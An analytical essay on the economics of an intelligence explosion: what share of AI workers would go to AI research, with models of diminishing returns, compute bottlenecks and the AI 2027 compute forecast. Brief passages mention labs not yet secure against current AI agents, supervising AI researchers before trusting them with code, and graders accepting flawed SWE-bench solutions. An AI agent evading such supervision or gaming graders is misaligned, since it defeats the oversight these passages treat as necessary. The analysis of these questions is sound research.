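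Ownership of compute is another difference. The largest network builders of the dot-com boom, such as Global Crossing and Level 3, had projects of roughly $10 billion to $14 billion, or up to about $26 billion in 2025 dollars. The five big spenders on AI infrastructure plan to spend an average of $151 billion each in 2026 alone. If one of them used most of its chips for research, it could shift a noticeable part of the world's AI labour by itself. No single website or telephone company could have done anything similar in 1999.

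However, the companies that own the chips often let other companies decide how to use them. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's AI compute was equivalent to around 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and that the frontier developers used less than half of it. Much of the rest belongs to cloud companies or their customers. A cloud company can rent its chips to the highest bidder, whatever it thinks of AI research. If a developer offers $6 an hour for a chip to do research and an insurer offers $5 to process claims, the developer gets the chip, but the insurer would get it by offering $7. Alphabet and Meta are in a different position because they develop models and also own large numbers of chips.

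OpenAI and Anthropic might rapidly increase their share of the world's compute over the next few years. Epoch AI thinks that continuing to grow that fast afterwards would require an economic transformation, in which AI does enough valuable work for the rest of the economy to pay for the growth.

### Quick profits and the need for revenue

The argument from the dot-com boom also assumes that ordinary applications would be the quickest way to profit from human-level AI, but AI applications have sometimes been slow to arrive. In Habryka's *AI Timelines* (2023), a written discussion among three forecasters, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy said that 2023 had brought the kind of products she had expected in 2021. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, agreed that useful applications had come slowly. But he thought that much of the difficulty came from making products for the general public, and that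 a company could use new abilities faster internally.

If Kokotajlo is right, AI research may be one of the quickest applications, because the company that builds the AI also uses it.

Kokotajlo also admitted to a mistake that weakens this point. For about three years he had assumed that at least one company would enthusiastically pursue the fastest route to human-level AI, if there was one. By 2023 he thought he had been wrong, and that AI companies might lack the necessary conviction or patience for tedious work. Companies may be just as slow to move AI workers into research, even when research would be more profitable.

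The need for revenue could also keep AI workers in ordinary jobs, because a company with large debts and equipment costs needs paying customers, however promising its research looks. The telecom industry built up nearly $300 billion of debt during its boom, which the Los Angeles Times described as a burden on an industry already in decline. AI companies and their suppliers have borrowed heavily too. Burry compared $400 billion of Nvidia chips with less than $100 billion of revenue from the AI products that people actually use. He thought that firms should perhaps spread the cost of such equipment over two to four years. Even over four years, the chips would cost $100 billion a year, which is more than all of that revenue, without counting electricity.

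Burry and Patel disagreed about how much those customers would ever buy. Burry argued that total spending grows by only 2% to 4% a year, and that the whole software market is worth less than $1 trillion. If AI replaces a $500 software licence with a $50 one, the customer gains but the industry earns less. Patel suspected Burry of assuming that there is only a fixed amount of software to write. He pointed out that big technology companies used to compete for about $400 billion a year in advertising, and that AI lets them compete for the tens of trillions spent on labour.

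Patel's comparison fits human-level AI workers better, because they would compete with human employees as well as other software. But if Burry is right and customers hire far fewer AI workers than their owners expect, the owners would have many to spare for research and less money to run them.

### What a crash would do

A crash would make this conflict worse. The fibre left unused after the dot-com crash stayed in the ground and could be used later, because cables last for decades. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* cites the economist Carlota Perez's view that financial speculation can leave useful infrastructure behind. AI chips, however, lose most of their value within a few years as newer ones replace them.

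An owner with chips that no customer wants has a strong reason to use them at once, because it has already paid for them and research only has to be worth more than the electricity and upkeep. Suppose an owner has 90,000 AI workers serving customers and 10,000 doing research, and then half of the customer demand disappears. If the owner moves the 45,000 idle workers to research, the share of its workers doing research rises from 10% to 55%.

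But the owner would also have less money for new chips. A reader commenting on a post by Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, argued that a crash could slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet, because a lot of AI progress comes from exponential growth in compute. The owner would have more than five times as many AI researchers as before, but they might have to use the same chips for years.

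## The case that most AI labour would do AI research

After a crash, AI workers might move into research because customers no longer wanted them. Some people expect most AI workers to do research even if there are plenty of customers, because they think better AI would be worth more to the workers' owner than anything else the workers could produce.

### Improving every worker at once

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has advised Open Philanthropy, made this argument in a 2023 interview with Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He expected AI workers to go wherever the returns were highest, which he thought would at first be improving AI software. The first chips made to a better design take a few months to produce and don't improve the chips already in the data centre, whereas better software can make every chip the company has more productive straight away.

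Suppose a company has 100,000 AI workers and moves 20,000 of them from serving customers to research for six months. It gives up 10,000 worker-years of paid work. If the research lets the same chips do 10% more work, the company gains 10,000 worker-years a year afterwards, so it recovers the lost work within a year. If it has meanwhile bought enough chips for a million AI workers, it recovers the lost work in about five weeks. A company that expects to own many more chips soon therefore has a reason to do its research now.

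The company could also keep the 20,000 workers serving customers and buy chips with what they earn. Say each earns $50,000 a year, and a chip that can run one more worker costs $20,000. In six months they earn $500 million, which buys enough chips for 25,000 more workers, compared with the equivalent of 10,000 from the research. But for a company with a million AI workers, the same research adds the equivalent of 100,000 workers, while $500 million still buys chips for only 25,000. So research suits a company that already has a lot of chips or can't get more at a reasonable price.

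Better AI workers also do better research. Shulman guessed that each doubling of what the software can do might take 25% to 35% more effort than the one before, while giving the company about twice as much labour to do it with. If so, research becomes more rewarding as it goes on, at least until the software nears its limits. Nobody has shown that the returns are this good, and if they aren't, the case that most AI labour would do research is much weaker.

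### Ten million researchers

Barnett argued in an essay on compute that the world's hardware could run 10 million AI workers, a small number compared with the human labour force. In the 2023 discussion under the essay, Larsen replied that he expected these workers to become 10 million additional AI researchers rather than be spread across the economy, and that their improvements to the software would compound.

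Finnveden compared the 10 million AI workers with the number of human machine-learning researchers in the world. The largest figure he could find was 300,000, and he suspected the real number was below 100,000. Ten million would be about 33 times the larger figure, and more than 100 times the real number if his suspicion was right.

He also explained why they might end up in research. If AI had suddenly become that capable, people would want to invest far more in AI research and chip production relative to everything else. Normally the workforce would grow more slowly than the investment, because training large numbers of people takes years. But a company only has to work out how to teach AI each skill once, and then all 10 million workers have it.

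Ordinary skills can be copied too. A company that teaches one AI worker to prepare tax returns can have a million tax preparers the next day. But the world has plenty of accountants and very few AI researchers, so copying matters more in research, where it relieves a shortage.

Barnett answered that his estimate was about deployment. He thought it at least somewhat likely that someone would train a roughly human-level AI within four years, but he expected many steps between that and an economy growing by 30% a year. He also thought a single company could get only enough compute for about 10^20 operations a second. At 10^15 per worker, that is 100,000 AI workers, a third of Finnveden's larger figure for human researchers. He expected almost every commercial developer to want a large part of its compute, probably most of it, for running models while it trained new ones.

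The number of researchers may also matter less than their talent. Finnveden acknowledged that perhaps one should count only the best researchers. Patel likewise argued to Shulman that a handful of people like Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, were responsible for many of the breakthroughs. Shulman agreed that some researchers contribute more than ten times as much as the average employee. But he thought AI could speed up research by doing huge amounts of simpler work that no company would hire people to do, such as writing a billion programming problems for other AIs to practise on.

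The hardware figures in this exchange are now out of date. Barnett's estimate implied at most about 2.5 million H100s in the world. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the total operating at the end of 2025 at roughly 16 million H100 equivalents. By Barnett's method, those could run about 64 million AI workers, which is 2% of the human labour force but more than 200 times Finnveden's 300,000. Both arguments still hold, because there is far too little hardware to replace most of the world's workers but more than enough for AI workers to outnumber human AI researchers.

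### Work that doesn't wait for customers

Barnett thought deploying AI widely would take one to three years even without regulation, because companies would need to build or convert hardware, and people would need time to change how they work. He also noted that most of the world's labour is partly physical and general-purpose robots were not yet impressive.

Finnveden replied that none of this would necessarily delay AI research. Only a few companies would have to deploy the AI workers, which could do the research without robots. Regulators might slow the use of AI in hospitals or banks, but he found it very unclear whether they would restrict what a company does with AI internally.

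Slow adoption alone could put most AI workers into research. A company might have 100,000 AI workers but customers ready for only 10,000 of them in the first year, 40,000 in the second and 90,000 in the third. If it put the rest into research, the research share would be 90%, then 60%, then 10%. The company could do this even if it valued research less than ordinary work, as long as it preferred research to leaving its chips idle.

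Since AI workers are easy to reassign, the company could move them back as customers became ready. It may use different AI systems for the two jobs. Shulman expected the largest models to work as researchers and managers, and much smaller ones to do the easy tasks, because using a giant model is wasteful when one a hundredth of its size will do. Reassigning a chip would then mean loading a different model onto it.

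Research's share of AI workers can therefore be much smaller than its share of compute. If a company splits its compute evenly between giant research models and customer-service models a hundredth of their size, only about 1% of its AI workers do research.

An AI company may be slow to use AI workers for its own research because it has to decide how far to trust them with its code and computers, just as a bank has to decide how far to trust an AI with its customers' accounts. The AI 2027 forecasters judge in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic are not yet secure against current AI agents. A careful company might hold back thousands of AI researchers until it could supervise them, and meanwhile hire out other AIs for work that needs less access.

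A developer with more chips than it needs can also rent some out. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, SpaceX's AI business was probably the fifth-largest user of AI compute among the frontier developers in 2025, and SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. Those companies may use it for research, but SpaceX evidently preferred the rent to giving all of that compute to its own researchers.

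### What a lead is worth

A company might also choose research over better-paid work because it wants to be ahead of its rivals. The value of a lead depends on how fast the technology improves. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman considered what would happen if the time AI software takes to double in capability fell from about a year to six months, then three, then one.

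Take a rival that is four months behind. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(4/12), or about 1.26. If it doubles every month, the same four months put the leader ahead by a factor of 2^4, or 16. (Four months is a realistic gap. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gives it as the distance between Chinese models and the best American ones on a combined index of AI benchmarks, though its authors suspect that the real gap is larger.)

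Shulman, who was mainly concerned with countries, told 80,000 Hours that a small initial difference in AI technology between two alliances could turn into a huge difference in economic or military power. A government that believed this might want its companies to keep their AI workers on research however much customers offered for other work, and might pay the companies to do so.

However, the factor of 16 assumes that the rival has to repeat the leader's work at the leader's pace. If the rival can copy each result within a month, the leader is never more than one doubling ahead. Copying may be fairly easy. In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading company is secure against well-resourced criminal groups and disloyal employees by mid-2026, but the forecasters now think that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is that secure.

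Stopping research would still be risky for a leading company, even though easy copying makes its lead less valuable. If it moved all of its researchers to customer work, it would lose a four-month lead in about four months, and could then charge only an ordinary price for a product no better than its competitors'. So a company might keep a large research staff just to stay level, even if it no longer hoped to get far ahead.

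The argument about national power also favours ordinary economic work. 80,000 Hours introduces Shulman's view by warning that a country slow to join an economic explosion could face rivals whose economies are ten, then a hundred, then a thousand times as large as its own. To avoid this, a country would need power plants, factories and robots, and building them would take a great deal of AI labour.

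### Who pays for the research

AIs doing research don't bring in money while they work, so somebody else has to pay for their chips. Shulman argued that each increase in scale could be justified by the revenue expected from the next one. In 2023, he said, people at Google and Microsoft talked of a percentage point of the search market as a billion-dollar matter, and the largest technology companies already had research budgets of tens of billions. AI revenue could eventually draw on the world's wages, which total $50 trillion to $70 trillion a year. In Patel's example, a model costs $100 million to train and earns $500 million, leaving $400 million after costs for the next model.

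If a company has to live on its revenue, its profit margin limits the research share. Let c be the yearly cost of running one AI worker and p the price that a customer pays for a year of its work. To cover the cost of all its AI workers, the company has to hire out at least a fraction c/p of them, so

s ≤ 1 − c/p.

If an AI worker costs $20,000 to run and earns $100,000, a fifth of the workers can cover the running costs of all of them, so up to 80% can do research. If competition lowers the price to $40,000, at most 50% can do research, and at $25,000, at most 20% can. The real limits would be lower because the company also has to pay for experiments and staff. AI workers' earnings can therefore fund a research majority only if customers pay more than twice what a worker costs to run.

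Shulman imagined far higher margins. He suggested that a future chip costing tens of thousands of dollars might do close to $10 million worth of work a year, because it would match the best software engineers and never sleep. The revenue from less than 1% of such chips could pay for all the others. But the company would also give up close to $10 million a year for each chip it kept for research. The price of the work would surely fall as the number of AI workers grew into the millions, so the company would lose less revenue on each research chip but also earn less from each of the others to fund research.

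Investors can cover the difference for a while, and they have been generous. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple what it spent in 2025. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that as the sums reach hundreds of billions of dollars, uncertain returns will lead investors to pay for some compute, wait to see what the company earns from the products it deploys, and then decide whether to pay for more. A company that kept nearly all of its AI workers in research would have little revenue to show them.

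A company that moved its AI workers from customers to research would also lose customers. Suppose a bank pays $10 million a year for AI workers, and their owner takes them back for six months of research. The owner loses $5 million if the bank waits, but $50 million if the bank signs a five-year contract with a rival. Turning away a new customer costs much less than abandoning an old one, so a company that wanted more AI researchers would probably keep serving its existing customers and put its new chips into research.

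### The AI 2027 forecast

Romeo Dean, who wrote the compute forecast for AI 2027 in April 2025, expected something similar of the leading AI company. He divided its compute as follows:

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI research workers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
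| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The customers' share of compute falls by more than half, but the company grows so fast that the amount they get rises from the equivalent of 75,000 H100s in 2024 to about 2 million in 2027. Dean's company pays for its research by serving them. He expected it to earn about $140 billion in 2027 and spend about $100 billion on compute.

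In this forecast, customers get more than twice as much of the compute that runs AI workers as research does, even though the company at first looks devoted to research. In late 2027, running AI workers takes 19% of the company's total compute, with 6 percentage points going to research workers and 13 to customers. Research therefore gets 6/19, or about 32%, of the compute that runs AI workers, up from about 3% in 2024. Dean kept the 6% from rising further because more AI researchers would have left too few chips for their experiments.

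Most of the AI labour in the forecast does AI research only if generating training data counts as labour. Work on data is AI research, so adding the 22% for data generation brings the research share to 28/41, or about 68%. But much of this work is less like a job than it sounds. Dean pictured OpenAI's models producing text in bulk in 2024, with the company keeping perhaps a sixteenth of GPT-4o's output.

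Dean called this division of compute a best guess, not an informed forecast. It also comes from a scenario in which AI improves extremely fast and the company delays releasing its best models because they are so useful internally. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* estimates that AI has progressed at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. Its forecasts now also allow for the time needed to train a new model before a software improvement takes effect, which makes a very fast takeoff less likely. The update does not revise the division of compute. Its forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't predict whether a government would let a company put so much of its compute into research.

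Even if most AI workers at one company did research, most AI workers worldwide could still do other work, because the frontier developers have only part of the world's AI compute. Suppose these developers together have half of the world's AI workers and put 80% of them into research, while everyone else's do ordinary work. Then 40% of AI workers worldwide do research.

### How long a majority would last

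Shulman expected AI workers to leave software research eventually. As the software approached the best that existing hardware could support, improvements would slow down and other work would become more valuable. Very little of the work he expected them to do next is AI research in the narrow sense. He thought they would design new chips and factories, make self-driving cars work, and guide people through unfamiliar physical jobs over a phone and headset. They would also help convert the car industry to making robots. He estimated that the industry makes enough machinery by weight each year for a billion human-sized robots.

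A calculation shows why an owner might go through these stages. Suppose the number of chips is fixed, and a year of research by all of a company's AI workers would make them 50% more productive from then on. The company gives up one year's revenue and gains half a year's revenue in each year that follows, so the research pays if the company can use the result for more than two years. Later, when a year of research adds only 10%, the result has to stay useful for more than ten years, and most companies would do better to start selling.

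Rivals shorten the period over which a company profits from an improvement. If they copy everything within a year and competition then passes the gain on to customers, the company recovers only half of its research costs, even at the start. It would then put all of its AI workers into research only if it feared falling behind or a government paid for the work.

Research may also come first in Davidson's takeoff model. For most AI labour to stay in research, either software would have to keep improving for decades without getting much harder to improve, or companies or countries would have to keep racing after the gains had become small. Shulman's argument depends on neither, because he expected the software gains to run out and the AI workers to move to other work.

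## Diminishing returns and the division of scarce compute

Shulman, Erdil and Barnett disagree about how valuable AI research would be, but they could all accept that an owner should move AI workers into research until the next one would add no more value there than in ordinary work. Value here means value to the owner, so research is less attractive when others share its benefits and more attractive when it gives the owner a lead over rivals.

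To apply the rule, we need to know how quickly research becomes less rewarding as more workers join it.

### When researchers get in each other's way

Ten times as many researchers rarely make discoveries ten times as fast. Some try the same idea at the same time, and once the most promising projects have enough people, newcomers have to take weaker ones. Economists describe these returns to parallel effort with an exponent, λ (lambda), where the speed of research is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power λ. Doubling the speed takes twice the researchers if λ is 1 and four times as many if λ is 0.5. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calls λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter.

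Research also slows down because ideas get harder to find, which is separate from the effect λ describes, since λ concerns people working at the same time. Easy gains, such as Tadepalli's example of removing duplicated text from training data, can be discovered only once, so ideas would get harder to find even with a single researcher.

Let V be the value of research if all AI workers did research, and W the value of ordinary work if they all did that. When a fraction s of them do research, the total value is

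V × s^λ + W × (1 − s).

Moving a little more labour into research gains λ × V × s^(λ−1) per unit and loses W. The best share is where the two are equal:

s = (λV ÷ W)^(1 ÷ (1 − λ)).

With λ = 0.5, this becomes s = (V ÷ 2W)², capped at 1. The best research share is about 6% if V is half of W, 25% if they are equal and 100% if V is twice W. Research gets most of the compute once V is more than about 1.4 times W.

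Suppose a company has 100,000 AI workers, who together would produce $5 billion a year in value if they all did research or all did ordinary work. With 10,000 in research, moving another 1,000 there adds about $77 million of research value and gives up $50 million of ordinary work, so the company should move them. With 25,000 in research, the next 1,000 would add slightly less than $50 million, so it should stop. This split produces $6.25 billion a year, compared with $5 billion from assigning all of them to one use.

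When V and W are equal, the result doesn't depend much on λ. The best share for research is 18% if λ is 0.3 and 30% if λ is 0.7. But the V needed for a research majority falls from about 2.1 times W to about 1.2 times W as λ rises over that range. Nobody has a good estimate of λ for AI research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models diminishing returns to parallel labour as a separate parameter, but its value is largely a guess.

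The example makes three simplifications. It assumes that every AI worker in ordinary work is worth the same, but customers would pay less for the millionth tax preparer than for the first, which would push more workers into research. It also uses a single fixed number for V, although the benefits of research arrive over years and can include improvements to the researchers themselves. Finally, the formula treats all researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects to models in which some number of first-year computer science students could equal Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If he is right, a few excellent AI researchers might be worth more than a crowd of average ones, and the research share would be a poor guide to the speed of research.

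This example's most serious omission is that research needs chips for trying out ideas as well as AI workers.

### Chips for thinking and chips for testing

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies are short of compute for experiments, not of researchers. It quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that the programme would move perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute.

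A chip that runs an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time. Inference Magazine concludes that if an AI researcher's ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers, a company shouldn't run any copies of it. This makes sense if the staff already have more good ideas than they can test. But an AI researcher could also reduce the amount of testing needed, for instance by designing a smaller experiment or stopping a failing one early.

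The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how well labour can replace experiments. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of experiment compute. If it is below 1, the shortage limits how fast research can go, however many AI workers are added.

A common formula makes this exact. Let E be experiment compute and L research labour, both measured relative to their starting levels. With equal weights, research output R is

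R = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

Now keep E at 1, set σ to 0.7 and let L grow without limit. ρ is about −0.43, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and R approaches 2^(7/3), or about 5. An unlimited supply of researchers would make research only about five times as fast. Other elasticities give very different ceilings:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10 times the researchers | Speed with 1,000 times | Speed with unlimited researchers |
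|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

The elasticity has little effect when a company multiplies its research staff by ten, but a large effect when it multiplies its staff by a thousand, as would happen with a sudden supply of AI workers.

A ceiling also means that a constant exponent such as λ = 0.5 overstates the gain from adding researchers. At an elasticity of 0.7, the first 1% increase in researchers raises output by 0.5%. Once the company has ten times as many researchers, another 1% raises output by only 0.27%, and at a hundred times, by 0.12%. Any duplicated work among researchers would lower these figures further. An owner following the equal-value rule would therefore stop adding AI researchers much sooner than the simple example suggests.

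The owner can use the same formula to decide how to divide chips within research. Suppose a company has a human research staff and 100 units of research compute, all running experiments. One unit could instead run as many AI workers as the company has human researchers, each just as good as a human. With an elasticity of 0.7, research goes fastest if about 19 units run AI workers and 81 run experiments. The company then has about 20 times as much research labour as before and does research 2.4 times as fast. If it gave AI workers 99 units, it would have 100 times the labour and a hundredth of the experiments, and research would fall to about a twentieth of its original speed.

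So the best number of copies is well above zero in this example, even though the AI workers are no better than the humans. It falls to zero only if labour can't replace experiments at all. OpenAI is already moving compute in this direction. It said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but suspect that spending on this use is still small compared with spending on staff and experiments.

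### Why use a number from factories?

The figure of 0.7 comes from Oberfield and Raval (2014), who estimated how easily capital and labour can replace each other in American manufacturing. Epoch AI applied it to AI research and concluded that progress from software alone would stall before efficiency improved tenfold. Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate for AI research itself. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) reports that a later version of the manufacturing study gives 0.5 to 0.7, but cautions that these figures describe traditional equipment, not AI. At 0.5, the maximum speed would be only twice the original.

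Giving compute and labour equal weight is another assumption, and it may overstate the importance of labour. If the Gemini researcher's guess is right and the elasticity is 0.7, compute would need a weight of about 0.8, and unlimited researchers would then speed up research by only about 70%. But his guess covered the whole programme, including its large training runs, so this result is tentative.

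In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson disputes the use of the factory number. He points out that such estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, while a takeoff could change it by a factor of thousands. The estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, because firms find new ways of working that use more of whatever is plentiful. Fast-thinking AI workers might reorganise in days or weeks, while a factory takes years.

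The factory studies measure the effect of adding workers, but AI workers might also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. The survey was small and concerned something nobody has observed, but it suggests that the quality of researchers could matter as much as unlimited numbers of average ones.

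Davidson also argues that better software lets the same chips run more experiments. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability, so both labour and experiments increase. The formula describes research in a single period, and *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* argues that even if extra labour achieves little in one period, the algorithms it produces make the same chips more productive in the next.

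A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that these need more compute as the runs grow. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, yet progress in algorithms hasn't slowed. This is good evidence against a strict need for near-frontier experiments, but weaker evidence against a need for compute in general, because experiment compute was growing quickly over the same period. Epoch AI notes that experiment compute and software efficiency have both grown about three- to fourfold a year in AI, faster than in other software fields.

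Davidson guesses that the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1, partly because he thinks a ceiling below ten times today's speed is implausible. He and the AI researchers he consulted can think of many ways to use abundant labour. Someone who finds a low ceiling plausible has no reason to accept his guess.

### What the AI companies' own choices show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the factory number with one based on AI companies. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

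The method uses the fact that compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. Companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee if compute can easily replace labour, and only a little more if it can't. When wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises by about 60% if the elasticity is 0.7 and quadruples if it is 2.

Whitfill and Wu fitted two models to the data. One uses raw research compute and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour and compute can easily replace each other. The other uses the number of near-frontier experiments that the compute could run. Each of these experiments became more expensive even as chips became cheaper, because training runs grew so quickly. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable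 from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

AI workers could speed up research without limit under the raw-compute model, but hardly at all under the frontier-experiments model. Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which model is correct. They note that if the raw-compute model were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed its estimate, but the estimate changed enormously.

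However, the frontier-experiments model also has a serious problem. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of its training compute, a ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong. They also had to count all employees, including those in sales and operations, and estimate many wages from job advertisements and similar sources.

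The high estimate is also sensitive to method. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 in principle puts a ceiling on research speed. With equal weights, that ceiling would be more than 300 times the original speed, too high to matter for a long time. The margin of error also includes 1. The paper therefore leaves the elasticity about as uncertain as before, although it makes clear that the answer depends on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones.

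### Later work and better tests

Cunningham and eight other economists, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive and offer no new estimate. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61, but it measures how well one research task, such as writing code, can replace another, such as choosing what to test. He leaves experiment compute to future work.

Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. Since this would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, or with both.

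Such a survey could rule out an elasticity near zero, because if the elasticity were that low, managers would say that doubling their researchers achieves nothing. It would have trouble distinguishing between higher values. With equal weights, doubling the researchers speeds up research by 38% if the elasticity is 0.7, 41% if it is 1 and 47% if it is 2.58, and no manager can guess precisely enough to tell these apart. We would learn much more from an experiment with a hundred times the usual labour, which AI workers could make affordable.

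METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recently studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's very uncertain estimate that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions. The contest shows that people can make a lot of progress with small experiments. But METR didn't vary labour and compute separately, so the results don't give an elasticity, and the models weren't human-level AI workers.

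Whitfill and Cunningham wrote in a research note for METR (2026) that they don't find the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Does research need customers?

AI research may also need records of AI doing real jobs, which come from ordinary work. Erdil made a modest version of this point, saying that AI companies would rely more on feedback from users. Reed (2026) goes further in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that AI can't become superhuman at most jobs without wide deployment. If so, an owner who puts every AI worker into research would eventually run short of the records that research needs.

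Reed starts from the claim that AI gets good at what it can practise. Programmers have left a vast public record of their work, because code is both the work and the record of it. For most other jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of the steps, so a model can read a great deal about negotiating with investors without ever having practised a negotiation.

Reed considers three replies. The first is that AI might learn from far fewer examples, but he answers that this doesn't help where there are none. The second is that AI workers might simulate the missing practice, but they would have trouble telling whether the simulation was realistic. He cites SWE-bench, a programming test where human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Simulation is harder still where success depends on what millions of customers want, since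 nobody knows that until they choose. The third is that researchers might build an AI that learns on the job as people do. Reed doubts that they could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a wide range of real problems to try it on.

The argument is weakest for AI research itself. Most of that work is writing code and running experiments, which AI workers can practise inside a data centre, so they could become much better researchers without working with customers. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that most of the economy pays for. In their model, progress in narrow abilities can accelerate without a similar acceleration in broad ones. An owner would then have better and better AI researchers but little new to sell, which would lower the value of research, V.

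Simulated tasks could also be more useful than Reed allows. He says that an engineer at Mechanize spends about a week building a task that corrects a single failure in a model, and he takes this as a sign that progress will be slow. But 10,000 human-level AI workers could build around 10,000 such tasks a week. Cunningham and colleagues also think that AI could help design its own training tasks. Somebody would still have to check the tasks against reality, perhaps by hiring a few experienced accountants to try the simulated accounts department. That takes far less contact with the real economy than deploying AI in every office.

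Since human-level AI workers can already do ordinary jobs, Reed's argument bears mainly on how they would become much better than people.

If deployment data is valuable, it shifts the best division of labour toward ordinary work. For example, if the data makes each AI worker in an ordinary job worth 20% more to its owner, the best research share under the earlier formula falls from 25% to about 17%, assuming λ = 0.5 and V equal to the original W. The effect would be smaller if customers refused to let the owner use their data.

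The value of the data would also diminish. The first few hundred AI workers processing insurance claims would probably reveal most of the mistakes that a hundred thousand would. If 500 workers in each of 100 occupations were enough, a company would need 50,000 in ordinary jobs to collect data. That is half of its workforce if it has 100,000 AI workers, but only 5% if it has a million.

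## How the research share changes feedback and doubling times

The share of AI workers that an owner assigns to research today affects how many AI workers it will have next year, because research drives the software feedback loop and ordinary work pays for the hardware feedback loop.

Feedback of this kind is common and usually harmless. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which power the tools engineers use to design better chips. That loop has run for decades without making chip progress faster and faster. Whether AI would behave differently depends on how strong its feedback loops are, and a little algebra shows how the research share affects this.

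### An equation for software progress

Let H be the number of chips that run AI workers, and let A be the number of workers each chip can run, which depends on the software. Software that makes each worker more productive can also count as a rise in A. The owner then has A × H workers, and a share s of them, or s × A × H, do research.

Most recent models borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI workers, it says that software improves at the speed

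dA/dt = δ × (sAH)^λ × A^(1−β).

Here δ is a constant for how productive researchers are, λ is the returns to parallel effort, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

growth rate = δ × (sH)^λ × A^(λ−β).

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) derives the same equation, using a single symbol for the compute that goes to research. The equation leaves out the chips that experiments need, so it overstates the benefit of large research shares.

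Better software has two opposite effects on the growth rate. It provides more researchers, which raises the rate by a factor of A^λ, but it also means that people have already found the easier ideas, which lowers the rate by a factor of A^β. On a fixed number of chips, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. People usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, with the threshold at 1. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which also passes 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.)

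The research share isn't part of r. An owner that raises s from 10% to 90% has nine times as many researchers, and if λ is 0.5, software improves √9 = 3 times as fast. If software took 12 months to double before, it now takes 4 months, at least at first. What happens next depends on r:

| r | Tenth doubling if the first takes 12 months (s = 10%) | Tenth doubling if the first takes 4 months (s = 90%) |
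|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 23 months | 7.6 months |
| 1.07 | 9.8 months | 3.3 months |
| 1.89 | 2.8 months | 0.9 months |

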